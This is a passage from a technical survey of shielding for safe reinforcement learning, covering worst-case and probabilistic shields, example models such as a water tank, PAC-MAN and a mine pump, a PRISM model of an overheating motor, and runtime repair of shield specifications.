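The second result is minimal interference. If the shield blocks an action, then in the game the environment can force a violation after that action using only moves that the abstraction permits. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an MDP in which each of those moves has a positive probability, so the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability whatever the agent does afterwards. The abstraction fits this MDP as well as it fits the real environment, so a shield built only from the abstraction has to block the action.

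The shield therefore interferes as little as possible for a given abstraction, and a better abstraction may let it allow more actions. If the outflow never exceeded a third of a litre a second, the agent could safely close the real tank's valve at 2 litres. The shield would still forbid this until somebody measured the outflow and corrected the abstraction.

The third result concerns learning. A shield and its environment together form a new MDP, in which unsafe actions are either missing or have the effects of their replacements. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore converges on this one too. The argument has some conditions:

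- The environment really is an MDP with discrete states and actions.
- The agent can observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. At 50 litres with the valve open, for example, the agent may close it if it has been open for three seconds but not if it has been open for one. An agent that sees only the level and the setting cannot tell these situations apart.
- When a post-shield has to choose a replacement itself, it follows a rule that stays the same over time. The rule may depend on the current state and the agent's ranking.

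The second condition is not needed for simple rules about the current state, provided that the latest observation also determines the state of the abstraction. The theorem only extends an existing convergence guarantee to shielded learning. Deep neural networks, which Alshiekh and colleagues used in two of their experiments, generally have no such guarantee.

### When the water does something else

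The system loses only "while the abstraction still holds". If the level changes in a way that the abstraction excludes, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, from which the system always wins. Without this rule, the environment could win every game by making an impossible move, and the solver would never find a shield. The arrow in a GR(1) specification plays the same role, because it makes the formula true once an assumption fails.

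Suppose the designers had assumed that the inflow never exceeds 1 litre a second. Synthesis would still succeed, and the limit for opening the valve would rise from 93 to 96 litres, since 96 + 3 = 99. If the agent opens the valve at 96 litres and 2 litres flow in, the level reaches 98 after one second. This exceeds the model's maximum of 97, so the game enters the paradise state. Every action keeps it there, so the shield permits any action, including leaving the valve open. If the valve stays open and another 2 litres flow in over the next second, the tank is full.

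Synthesis cannot detect such a mistake, because the solver has only the model to work with. It can, however, reveal a model that is too pessimistic. If the designers had allowed the inflow to drop to zero while the valve is open, perhaps because the water supply might fail, the specification would be unrealizable. No shield would exist, because the tank could lose a litre every second whatever the valve did. To guarantee that the tank never runs dry, the designers must therefore assume a reliable water supply, with a minimum inflow while the valve is open (1 litre a second) at least as large as the maximum outflow (also 1).

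The shield follows the abstraction as it runs, so it can at least detect a departure. Könighofer and colleagues advise designers to define a fallback, such as braking or landing, for states outside the winning region. A fallback would also be sensible for the paradise state, even though that state is formally inside the region. Another response is to repair the specification while the system is running.

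### Five experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the tank. In the grid worlds, a robot has to visit coloured regions in a given order.

| Task | Rules | What the shield was given | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | Don't hit a wall, and don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | An exact model of the grid | 2 seconds |
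| 15 × 9 grid | Don't hit a wall or the other robot, which circles the centre | An exact model of the grid and the other robot | 0.6 seconds |
| Car driving around a block | Don't hit a wall | Which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall, computed from its position and heading | 2 seconds |
| *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers | Depth, oxygen and number of divers, computed from the simulator's state | Not reported |
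| Water tank | The four formulas above | The ranges of inflow and outflow | Less than 1 second |

None of the shielded agents broke a rule, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shield made no difference to the agent's performance in *Seaquest*, but it usually sped up learning in the other tasks. On the tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time.

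The grid worlds also show that penalties can be counterproductive. In the smaller one, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward. In the larger one, only one agent found the best route. It had a shield, ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for actions the shield rejected. Shielded agents that received penalties or proposed only one action at a time settled on a worse route.

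It is less clear how much of the gain in speed is due to shielding itself. The shields for the grid worlds contained an exact model of everything relevant to safety, which the unshielded agents had to discover by crashing. The comparison of TLPlan with automatic planners was similar, since one side also had more knowledge. Könighofer and colleagues give this kind of explanation for a demonstration in which a drone delivers parcels while another drone may try to collide with it. The shielded agent learned in a fraction of the time because the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone. That is a good reason to use a shield if the goal is a working drone. But Könighofer and colleagues also point out that a shield can slow learning down, since visits to unsafe states can help an agent to generalise.

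The car and *Seaquest* experiments depended on hand-made labelling functions. Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain the 60-pixel threshold for the car, but it looks generous. The car moves 3 pixels and can turn 7.5 degrees per step, so it needs 12 steps and a little over 20 pixels of forward movement to turn away from a wall straight ahead. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield got exact depth and oxygen values from the simulator. A real submarine has gauges for both, so this is plausible. A rule about avoiding other objects would have been harder to supply, because a real submarine would need a way to detect them. The two rules in the experiment don't cover other objects, so the shielded submarine could still be hit.

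### Is the hand-written model avoidable?

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that the shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. They consider this unavoidable when an action can be safe in one state of the environment and unsafe in another, because the shield could not distinguish the two cases without a model. They also think building an abstraction is worth the effort, since it improves learning as well as safety.

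The tank shows why the condition about the environment's state matters. The two rules about how long the valve keeps its setting refer only to the agent's own actions, so a shield could enforce them without a model of the water. The two rules about the level require such a model, because the effect of opening the valve depends on the flow.

The argument is partly convincing, because no method can prevent the first flood without some information about what causes floods. But this information does not have to be a model that a person writes before training. It could come from records of the tank's past behaviour, or from a simulator in which floods do no harm. The claim that the effort is well spent is also hard to assess, because Alshiekh and colleagues report how long synthesis took but not how long people worked on the abstractions. The tank's abstraction presumably took minutes, but one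 for a car in real traffic would take much longer.

Two papers reduce different parts of this burden. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single function call generates the model from a simulated grid world, so the user doesn't have to write or even inspect it. This works because the grid world's program is already a complete model, whereas a real tank has no such program. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with environments whose probabilities are uncertain. It proves that its shield is sound and always leaves the agent an action, but the theorem assumes that a finite safety abstraction is already given.

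For Könighofer and colleagues, how to obtain a reliable model is still the first of the open questions. They stress that every guarantee is relative to the model. If the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it, and no shield can ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Their review also describes several other limits:

- **Size:** Current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination, makes a model much smaller.
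- **Hidden information:** Shields usually assume that the exact state is known. If only part of it is visible, computing a policy is hard or even undecidable (no algorithm can solve every case). A cautious shield that forbids some safe actions may still be feasible.
- **Several agents:** Most verification problems are undecidable when the agents are distributed, although researchers have built shields for some such systems.
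- **Liveness:** A shield can stop a drone from draining its battery before it arrives, but it cannot easily make the drone arrive. If it intervenes, it may do so too early, because the agent might have reached the destination by itself later.
- **Worst cases:** An absolute guarantee may be impossible if other vehicles can behave in any way at all. Designers can then accept a small risk instead, which requires a model with probabilities.

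According to the review, researchers first applied shielded learning to computer games and have only recently moved on to robotics and autonomous driving.

### Numbers instead of propositions

The tank's shield works with whole litres, but water levels are continuous, so rounding makes it forbid some safe actions. At 3.5 litres, closing the valve is safe, because at least half a litre is left after three seconds, but a shield that rounds down to 3 litres forbids it. Finer steps would reduce the number of safe actions forbidden but add states, and somebody has to choose the step size.

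Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, avoid this manual discretisation. LTL modulo theories is an extension of LTL in which comparisons between numbers can take the place of atomic propositions. In their main example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step, the agent chooses a whole number y, and the specification is:

G( (x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x) )

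If x is 5 at one step and 10 at the next, y must be greater than 9 because of the earlier value and at most 10 because of the current one. If the agent proposes 11, the shield changes its output to 10, the only legal value.

A shield cannot list every possible number, so the method first replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable. It then adds a formula that records which combinations of these variables are possible. For example, when x is below 10, "y > 9" and "y ≤ x" cannot both be true. The result is an ordinary LTL specification that a standard synthesis tool can solve, and it has a controller exactly when the original does. While the system runs, another component turns the true-or-false answers back into numbers. If several outputs are safe, it can return the one closest to the agent's proposal.

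Rodríguez and colleagues build a shield either from the full winning region, which interferes less, or from a single controller, which is faster to compute but may override some safe outputs. On 13 specifications from earlier work by Wu and others, their method took about 0.16 milliseconds on average to produce an output, compared with 0.56 for the older method.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied this logic to a simulated robot that finds its way without a map. The robot measures the distance to obstacles with lidar, a sensor that sends out beams of light in fixed directions. Kim and colleagues worked out the robot's movements by hand and put them into the formulas. The rule for driving forward is, for each beam at the front:

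l·|cos θ| ≤ W/2 → a + H < l·|sin θ|

Here l is the distance the beam measures, θ is its angle after the robot has turned, W is the robot's width, a is the length of the planned move and H is the distance from the sensor to the robot's front. The left side is true if the obstacle is in the strip the robot is about to cover, and the right side then requires the robot to stop before reaching it. Another rule forbids right turns if any beam measures less than the threshold calculated in advance for that beam.

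With real numbers, the check for realizability may run forever. Kim and colleagues therefore consider only specifications where the relevant next values follow exactly from the current values and the action. They prove that the check always ends for these specifications, so the proof would not apply to a robot whose wheels slip.

Collision rules alone kept the worst agents safe, but the agents moved back and forth in front of obstacles until time ran out. Kim and colleagues added a rule against repeating recent actions in the same place. If this rule covers too many actions, the robot can run out of legal moves. With one combination of settings, this never happened in 500 test runs, but the realizability check showed that it could.

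The collision shield eliminated collisions for the trained agents, two of which had collided in about 3 per cent of runs without it. The most severe test used an agent that had no access to the lidar and crashed in 78 per cent of runs without the shield. With the collision shield alone, it had no collisions and reached its goal in 40 per cent of runs, up from 22 per cent. The rule against repetition raised this to 47 per cent, and choosing the safe action closest to the agent's proposal raised it to 69 per cent.

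In these last two settings, the agent without lidar still collided in about 1 per cent of runs, even though the shield's formulas had passed the realizability check. Kim and colleagues attribute the collisions to obstacles the lidar had not fully detected and expect more beams to prevent such collisions. The formulas refer to what the beams measure, so an obstacle between two beams does not violate them until the robot hits it.

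## Probabilistic shields: PAC-MAN and slippery grid worlds

The water tank's shield blocks an action whenever the abstraction permits a later violation, however unlikely. In a random environment, almost every useful action may have a small chance of leading to a violation. Suppose the agent controlling the overheating motor must choose "run" or "rest" before it knows the load, and each load is heavy with probability 0.1. Running a cold motor might then make it warm, and two more heavy loads would burn it whatever the agent did. A worst-case shield would therefore never let the motor run.

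In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) accept a small risk instead. Their shield uses an MDP, which gives the probability of each outcome, to block only actions much riskier than the safest one available.

### The risk of an action

The risk of an action is the probability of a later violation if the agent takes this action now and makes the safest possible choice at every later step. Let V(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation from state s, so V(s) is 1 if s is already unsafe. Then:

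risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

The sum covers all possible next states s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching s′. For every other state, V(s) is the lowest risk of any action in s. A probabilistic model checker, a program that computes such probabilities, can solve these equations for large models, but the motor is small enough to do by hand. V(cold) is 0, because the agent can rest forever. Resting is also the safest choice in the other two states, so:

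V(warm) = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · V(hot)

V(hot) = 0.9 · V(warm) + 0.1 · 1

The solution is V(hot) = 0.1/0.91, or about 11 per cent, and V(warm) is a tenth of that. The risks of all six actions follow.

| State | Risk of resting | Risk of running |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0% | 0.11% |
| Warm | 1.10% | 2.09% |
| Hot | 10.99% | 19.89% |

The simplest threshold is a fixed limit. With a limit of 1 per cent, the agent may run a cold motor, which is already an improvement on the worst-case shield. But if the motor becomes warm, the agent has no permitted action, because even resting has a risk of 1.1 per cent. To prevent such deadlocks, Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one in the same state. They choose a number δ between 0 and 1 and allow action a if:

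δ · risk(s, a) ≤ V(s)

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions; with δ = 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one; and with δ = 0, it allows every action. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has an action available.

This relative rule gives odd results for the motor. With δ = 0.5, it allows an action only if its risk is at most twice that of the safest action. The agent may therefore run a hot motor, at a risk of almost 20 per cent, because resting carries more than half that risk, but it may not run a cold motor, at a risk of 0.11 per cent, because resting then carries no risk. Whenever a risk-free action exists, the rule is as strict as a worst-case shield.

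A common alternative is a shield with a fixed limit that allows the least risky actions as a fallback when no action meets the limit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant in which the limit applies over a fixed number of future steps and the fallback also includes actions almost as safe as the safest one.

### Modelling the ghosts

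In the arcade game PAC-MAN, the player moves Pac-Man through a maze to eat dots while ghosts try to catch him. The specification is short because Pac-Man only has to avoid being caught. The model takes more work because the risks depend on how the ghosts move.

Jansen and colleagues estimated the ghosts' behaviour by watching them in small mazes. They divided each maze into zones by distance and direction from the ghost, such as near and to the north, and counted which way the ghost went when Pac-Man was in each zone. If a ghost at a junction went left 30 times and right 10 times while Pac-Man was near and to the north, the model gives these moves probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The same model then works in larger mazes. Somebody still has to choose the zones, which means assuming that a ghost behaves the same way wherever Pac-Man is within a zone.

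The dots affect the score but not the danger. Each dot can be present or eaten, so each one doubles the number of states. Leaving them out reduced the MDP for the classic maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². That is still far too many to check at once, so Jansen and colleagues made further cuts:

- **Short horizon:** They calculated risks for the next ten steps only. Over an unlimited period, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in the learned model add up.
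- **Small pieces:** They built a separate MDP for each situation in which Pac-Man has to choose, containing only the states he could reach within the horizon. A ghost too far away to reach him in that time could be left out.
- **One ghost at a time:** They calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. For instance, risks of 10 and 20 per cent from two ghosts give a total of 1 − 0.9 · 0.8, or 28 per cent.

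This left many MDPs with about a million states each, which the model checker Storm could handle. The largest maze took almost six hours on a single processor core.

The simple learning agent based its decisions on the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was close, and it trained for 300 games. It got 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze. It lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. The table gives average results during training.

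| Maze and ghosts | Model checks | Time | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 5,912 | 10 minutes | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 5,841 | 18 minutes | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 51,732 | 61 minutes | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 269,426 | 5.5 hours | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

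The shield helped a great deal in the small mazes, although the unshielded agent was a weak baseline that won only 4 per cent of games against a single ghost. In the largest maze, a ghost still caught the shielded agent in almost every game. Its average score of 340 means that it had eaten at least 84 dots before being caught, so the shield delayed the violation but did not prevent it.

Jansen and colleagues blame the ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep Pac-Man from being encircled by three or four ghosts. Treating the ghosts separately may add to the problem. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost at each end, he can escape from either one by running towards the other. The calculated risk from each ghost can therefore be low, and so can the combined risk, even though he is trapped.

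The second test was a simulated warehouse, where a forklift collects packages and takes them to the exit while other forklifts do the same. Some corridors are too narrow for two forklifts to pass. Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, since every forklift has to go there. The success rate was 16 per cent without a shield, 31 per cent with two shielded crossings and 71 per cent with eight. Shielding more than eight made very little difference. A designer who knows where accidents are likely can therefore save much of the computation by shielding only those places.

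### Computing the shield during play

The six hours were spent on situations that Pac-Man might never encounter. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) calculate risks only for the next decision. They tested this on a version of the computer game *Snake* in which two snakes compete to eat their apples first. A snake chooses its direction only at corners and crossings, so while it travels along a corridor, the program has time to build a small MDP of the near future and check it. If the other snake chooses a corridor in the meantime, the program can update the risks.

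Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest case. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and looking almost 30 steps ahead took more than ten seconds on average. With a 15-step horizon, the shielded agent never lost a game through a collision. After training, it won about 96 per cent of its games, compared with 54 per cent for the unshielded agent.

Online shielding avoids most of the computation otherwise done before the game, but it still requires the same modelling. The program needs the probability that the other snake will take each corridor, and Könighofer and colleagues assume that somebody supplies it.

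### What the threshold promises

The risk of an action is calculated assuming that the agent will play as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield doesn't make it do so. At the next step, the agent may take another risk just within the limit. If it accepts a 1 per cent chance of failure 100 times, it fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, even though every action met a limit of 1 per cent.

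The same thing happens to the motor, even though each action is much less risky. An agent that runs the motor whenever it is cold and otherwise rests takes a 0.11 per cent risk with each run. After 1,000 runs, the probability that the motor has burnt out is about 67 per cent.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation highly likely. They considered calculating risks assuming the agent later makes the worst choices, but a fixed limit on these risks could leave the agent with no permitted action or restrict it too much. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that the relative shield has no formal guarantee and may violate safety in practice.

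*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent faces three hazards in a row. Each hazard destroys the agent with probability 0.1 unless the agent avoids it. The agent can avoid the first two but not the third, so its lowest possible probability of failure is 10 per cent and its highest is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent.

Suppose the designer wants the total risk to stay below 20 per cent. Taking one avoidable hazard gives a total of 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, which is acceptable, but taking both exceeds the limit. A shield that applies the 20 per cent limit to each action still allows both, because it calculates a risk of 19 per cent each time. To enforce the limit on the total, the shield has to record whether the agent has already taken the first hazard.

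Hamel-De le Court and colleagues put this memory into the state by adding a risk budget q, the highest probability of failure that is still acceptable. Along with each action, the agent chooses a budget q(s′) for every possible next state. The choice must satisfy two conditions:

- Σ P(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q, so on average the agent doesn't give out more risk than it has.
- q(s′) ≥ V(s′), so each next state gets at least the risk that is unavoidable there.

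In the three-hazard example, the agent starts with a budget of q = 0.2. If it takes the first hazard, the budget after surviving must satisfy 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · q(s′) ≤ 0.2, so it is at most 0.111. Taking the second hazard would then require a budget of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the agent avoids the first hazard, it keeps the full 0.2 and may take the second.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the limit then holds for the whole run, and that the best policy under an exact shield is also the best of all safe policies. In their experiments, the shielded agents stayed within their limits during and after training. One experiment used a PAC-MAN game with a single ghost, more than 100,000 states even without the coins, and a limit of 1 per cent for a game of up to 1,000 steps. A limit on the whole run is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on each action, but the agent has to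 learn to manage its budget as well as choose its moves, so the shield can't simply be added to an already trained agent.

### Why a perfect probabilistic shield is impossible

The worst-case shield for the water tank keeps every agent safe and never interferes with one that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can guarantee both when the acceptable probability of failure is strictly between 0 and 1.

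Their proof amounts to this example. A coin toss sends an agent into the left or the right room. Each room has a safe door and a deadly one, and a probability of death of up to 50 per cent is acceptable. An agent that would choose the deadly door in either room alone is acceptable, but one that would choose it in both rooms is not, because it always dies.

Suppose the agent is in the left room and heads for the deadly door. The shield cannot see what it would have done in the right room. If the shield stops it, it may be interfering with an acceptable agent. If a shield never interferes with acceptable agents, it must allow the deadly door in the left room and, by the same argument, in the right one. It then also allows the agent that always dies. (The budget method gets around this because the agent has to divide its budget between the rooms before the coin toss.)

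Heck and colleagues therefore examine shields with only one of the two properties. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation not yet observed. It never stops an acceptable agent, but it lets some unacceptable ones through. A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible in those situations. It makes every agent safe, but in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a worst-case shield.

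Some shields between these extremes keep every agent within the limit but cannot allow anything more without losing that guarantee. In the story, one such shield allows the deadly door only on the left and another only on the right. Heck and colleagues work toward such a shield by starting with only the safest actions and going through a record of what the agent wanted to do. They permit each choice if even the most dangerous agent that the enlarged shield allows would stay within the limit.

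The record can come from earlier runs, or the shield can collect it while it operates. A shield that collects its own record must wait until the current run ends before adding a choice, so it blocks that choice the first time. If it added choices during a run, it would allow the deadly door in whichever room the agent entered, because it had not yet allowed the one in the other room.

The next table compares this online shield with two others, for agents trained to seek reward without regard to safety. Each entry gives the probability of failure, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. In the corridor, the agent moves over slippery cells near a pit. In the power task, it serves as many requests as it can before a battery runs out. The additive shield allows any action whose risk is within a fixed amount of the lowest available risk.

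| Task and limit | No shield | Worst-case shield | Additive shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 2% | 10.0%; 20% |
| Corridor, 20% | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 94% |
| Power, 1% | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; about 100% | 1.0%; 79% |
| Power, 20% | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; about 100% | 6.2%; 87% |

In the corridor, the worst-case shield blocked 98 per cent of the agent's choices, even when the agent already met the 20 per cent limit without a shield. In the power task, the additive shield had no effect at any limit, presumably because each risk the agent took was small enough to pass on its own. The original relative shield behaved exactly like the worst-case one in all the tests, because each task had a way to avoid failure altogether.

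These shields are practical for models of this size. The largest model had about 87,000 states, and even the slowest shield answered more than 700 queries a second. But all of the shields assume that the designer knows the full MDP, including its probabilities. According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designers rarely know these probabilities in practice.

### Writing the model for TempestPy

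The tools for building such shields have not been widely used in reinforcement learning. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Stefan Pranger and Bettina Könighofer identify two barriers. One is that Tempest, which they believe is the only available tool for synthesising shields in probabilistic environments, mainly runs from the command line, whereas most reinforcement learning researchers work in Python. These researchers had to write their own code to read Tempest's output and connect it to the learning program. The new TempestPy library does this for them.

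The other barrier is the model. The user has to write it in the language of PRISM, another probabilistic model checker, and leave out everything irrelevant to safety. For the motor, a PRISM model could look like this:

```
mdp
module motor
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 cold, 1 warm, 2 hot, 3 burnt
  [rest] s=0 -> (s'=0);
  [run]  s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=1);
  [rest] s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=2);
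  [run]  s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [rest] s=2 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [run]  s=2 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [] s=3 -> (s'=3);
endmodule
label "burnt" = (s=3);
```

Each line in the middle names an action, the state in which it is available, and its possible results with their probabilities. The specification, `Pmin=? [ F "burnt" ]`, is even shorter and specifies the lowest probability of eventually reaching a burnt state. Replacing `F` with `F<=15` would restrict this to the next 15 steps. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action once, before training, and the user sets a fixed limit on that risk. If no action in a state meets the limit, a pre-shield offers the least risky ones.

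The user must also supply the labelling function, which Pranger and Könighofer call a translation function. It is Python code that takes the learning agent's observation and returns the values of the variables in the PRISM model. If the model uses the agent's coordinates and the observation contains them, the function only has to copy them. For the motor, it would have to turn a temperature into 0, 1, 2 or 3.

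An expert could write the motor's model in a few minutes, but the probabilities need more care than the syntax. A syntax error would normally produce an error message, but a wrong probability produces a wrong risk without any warning. If heavy loads are twice as common as the designer thinks, the risk of running a cold motor is 0.95 per cent instead of 0.11, almost nine times as high.

### Automatic models for slippery grids

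To reduce the modelling work, Pranger and Könighofer created MiniGridSafe, an extension of a popular library of grid worlds. It adds slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other characters that patrol, wander or follow the agent. The software generates readable PRISM models that match the grids by construction, so the user needs no translation function.

If the grid contains other characters, the generated model is a game in which they may do whatever harms the agent most. A shield built from this model does not depend on estimates of their behaviour.

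Pranger and Könighofer ran two experiments and averaged each over five training runs:

- **Slippery cliff:** The agent has to reach a goal without touching lava, and on slippery tiles it slides sideways with probability 0.1. With limits of 1 and 0.1 per cent, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training.
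- **Patrolling adversary:** The agent has to reach a goal without being caught. With a limit of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned the task and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the adversary went on catching it.

Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the threshold whatever the environment does. With the adversary, this covers the whole run, because the risk of each action is zero and so the total is too. On the cliff, the 1 per cent limit applies to each action, so the risk over a whole run may be higher for an agent that often walks close to the edge. The shielded agents' few accidents are therefore compatible with the guarantee, but it doesn't specify how many to expect.

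TempestPy also needs a list of all the model's states, which restricts it to small state spaces. It could not handle the classic PAC-MAN maze, with its 10¹² states, as one model, so a user would have to split the problem first, as Jansen and colleagues did. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which don't need such a list. They also want to generate models automatically for other libraries, including the robot simulation library Isaac Lab.

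## When the hand-written model is wrong: the mine pump and Atari games

Once the water in the tank behaves in a way that the abstraction rules out, the shield permits every action. Georgescu and colleagues propose a shield that detects when this happens and repairs its specification while the agent is running. Other researchers avoid writing a model by hand, by searching ahead in a game's emulator or learning the model from experience.

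### Two rules that collide

The main example is a pump that keeps water out of a mine. Running it while methane is present risks an explosion. At each step the environment sets the propositions highwater and methane, and the controller sets pump. Engineers write four formulas, in which P is the "previously" operator from the traffic rules:

| Kind | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | G(highwater → X pump) | After high water, the pump runs |
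| Guarantee 2 | G(methane → X ¬pump) | After methane, the pump is off |
| Assumption 1 | G((P pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater) | Two steps of pumping clear the high water |
| Assumption 2 | G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) | High water and methane never coincide |

Georgescu and colleagues adopt the last assumption "for simplicity", but the specification is unrealizable without it. If both propositions are true at step 7, guarantee 1 requires the pump to be on at step 8 and guarantee 2 requires it to be off. No action satisfies both, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

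The pump's behaviour then depends on incidental programming details. The paper gives a simple winning strategy whose first line switches the pump off if there is methane and whose second line switches it on if the water is high. If both conditions held, a program that ran these lines in order would run the pump despite the methane. With the lines swapped, it would leave the pump off and let the water rise. Both programs are correct under the original assumptions.

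### The repair loop

The repair procedure comes from work that Titus Buckworth and colleagues published in 2023. Georgescu and colleagues connect it to a running shield:

1. A monitor compares every new state with the assumptions. When high water and methane coincide, it pauses the agent and passes on the trace so far.
2. A program called ILASP looks for weaker assumptions that permit this trace. It uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules consistent with given examples. The simplest solution here is to delete assumption 2.
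3. Spectra, the GR(1) tool, tests whether a controller can still satisfy the original guarantees. If one can, the repair ends with a new shield. For the mine pump, none can.
4. Spectra therefore produces a counterstrategy for the environment. ILASP uses it to find weaker guarantees that the environment can no longer defeat in this way, which may take several rounds. Guarantee 1 becomes G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump).
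5. Spectra computes the winning region of the repaired specification, and the agent continues with the new shield.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the result permits the observed trace and is realizable, and that no assumption or guarantee has become stronger. The agent also has a legal action in its current state, so it can continue acting.

The theorem does not determine which guarantee to weaken. The procedure could equally have weakened guarantee 2 to G((methane ∧ ¬highwater) → X ¬pump). This would meet every condition of the theorem, but the pump would run in methane whenever the water was high. Georgescu and colleagues decide which guarantee to weaken by assuming that pumping after methane is highly dangerous, which is knowledge about mines that none of the four formulas contains.

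Under the repaired rule, the mine may flood if the methane never clears. Georgescu and colleagues therefore tried a version that requires high water to clear eventually. This version was unrealizable in Spectra until they added the assumption GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane), which means that methane is absent for two consecutive steps infinitely often. The failed check is useful because it makes the designer state this dependence explicitly. But the new assumption is a liveness property, so the monitor can only warn that no such two-step window has occurred for a long time.

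### Results for the pump

High water and methane never coincided in the training simulation, but they could in the test, where methane episodes lasted four steps on average. The reward subtracts penalties for electricity use, switching and high water, so values closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Runs that kept the rules in training | Runs that kept the rules in the test | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
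| Fixed controller, original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent, static shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

The static shield in the table enforced both guarantees where it could and let the agent's action through where the two conflicted. The agent spent about 99 per cent of its time inside the winning region but broke the methane rule in every test run. Agents taught to limit violations by two standard methods, which don't block actions, followed the rules throughout training but in only about 1 per cent of test runs.

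"Rules" here means the repaired rules, so a perfect score does not show that the mine stayed dry. Scoring against these is fair because no controller could have kept the original rules, but it assumes that the methane rule takes priority over the water rule. The table also gives little evidence about the benefit of repairing the rules during operation. The adaptive shield's agent earned much more than the fixed controller with the repaired specification, but it had learned when pumping was cheap, and the fixed controller had not. A learning agent whose shield had the repaired rule from the start would have been a better comparison.

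### Results in *Seaquest*

The second experiment, again in the submarine game *Seaquest*, includes that comparison. The engineers assumed that each step under water uses one unit of oxygen, but in the test, consumption doubled once 48 of the 64 units were left.

The repair deleted one assumption and two of the four recurring goals, the rescues of the divers at the two greatest depths. This was reasonable. The submarine changes its depth by 4 at each step, so it takes 34 steps to reach the third diver, at a depth of 68, and return. At the faster rate of oxygen use, the trip would need 68 units, more than a full tank. The submarine can still reach the second diver, at a depth of 44.

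| Agent | Runs with enough oxygen in training | Runs with enough oxygen in the test | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 19% | 0% | 0 |
| Static shield, original specification | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Static shield, repaired in advance | 100% | 100% | 76 |
| Adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | 59 |

The gap between the last two rewards may be due to chance, since each agent had five training runs and the standard errors were 14 and 20. So the adaptive shield did about as well as one whose designer had known of the change beforehand. The two methods without a shield also kept enough oxygen in every test run, but they were so cautious that they earned only 20 to 22 points.

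The change was mild, however. The engineers had already included a proposition for the faster rate, a rule for what happens when it is true, and assumptions that it never becomes true, so the repair only had to delete one of these assumptions. If the submarine had begun to use three units a step, ILASP would have had to revise the consumption rule itself.

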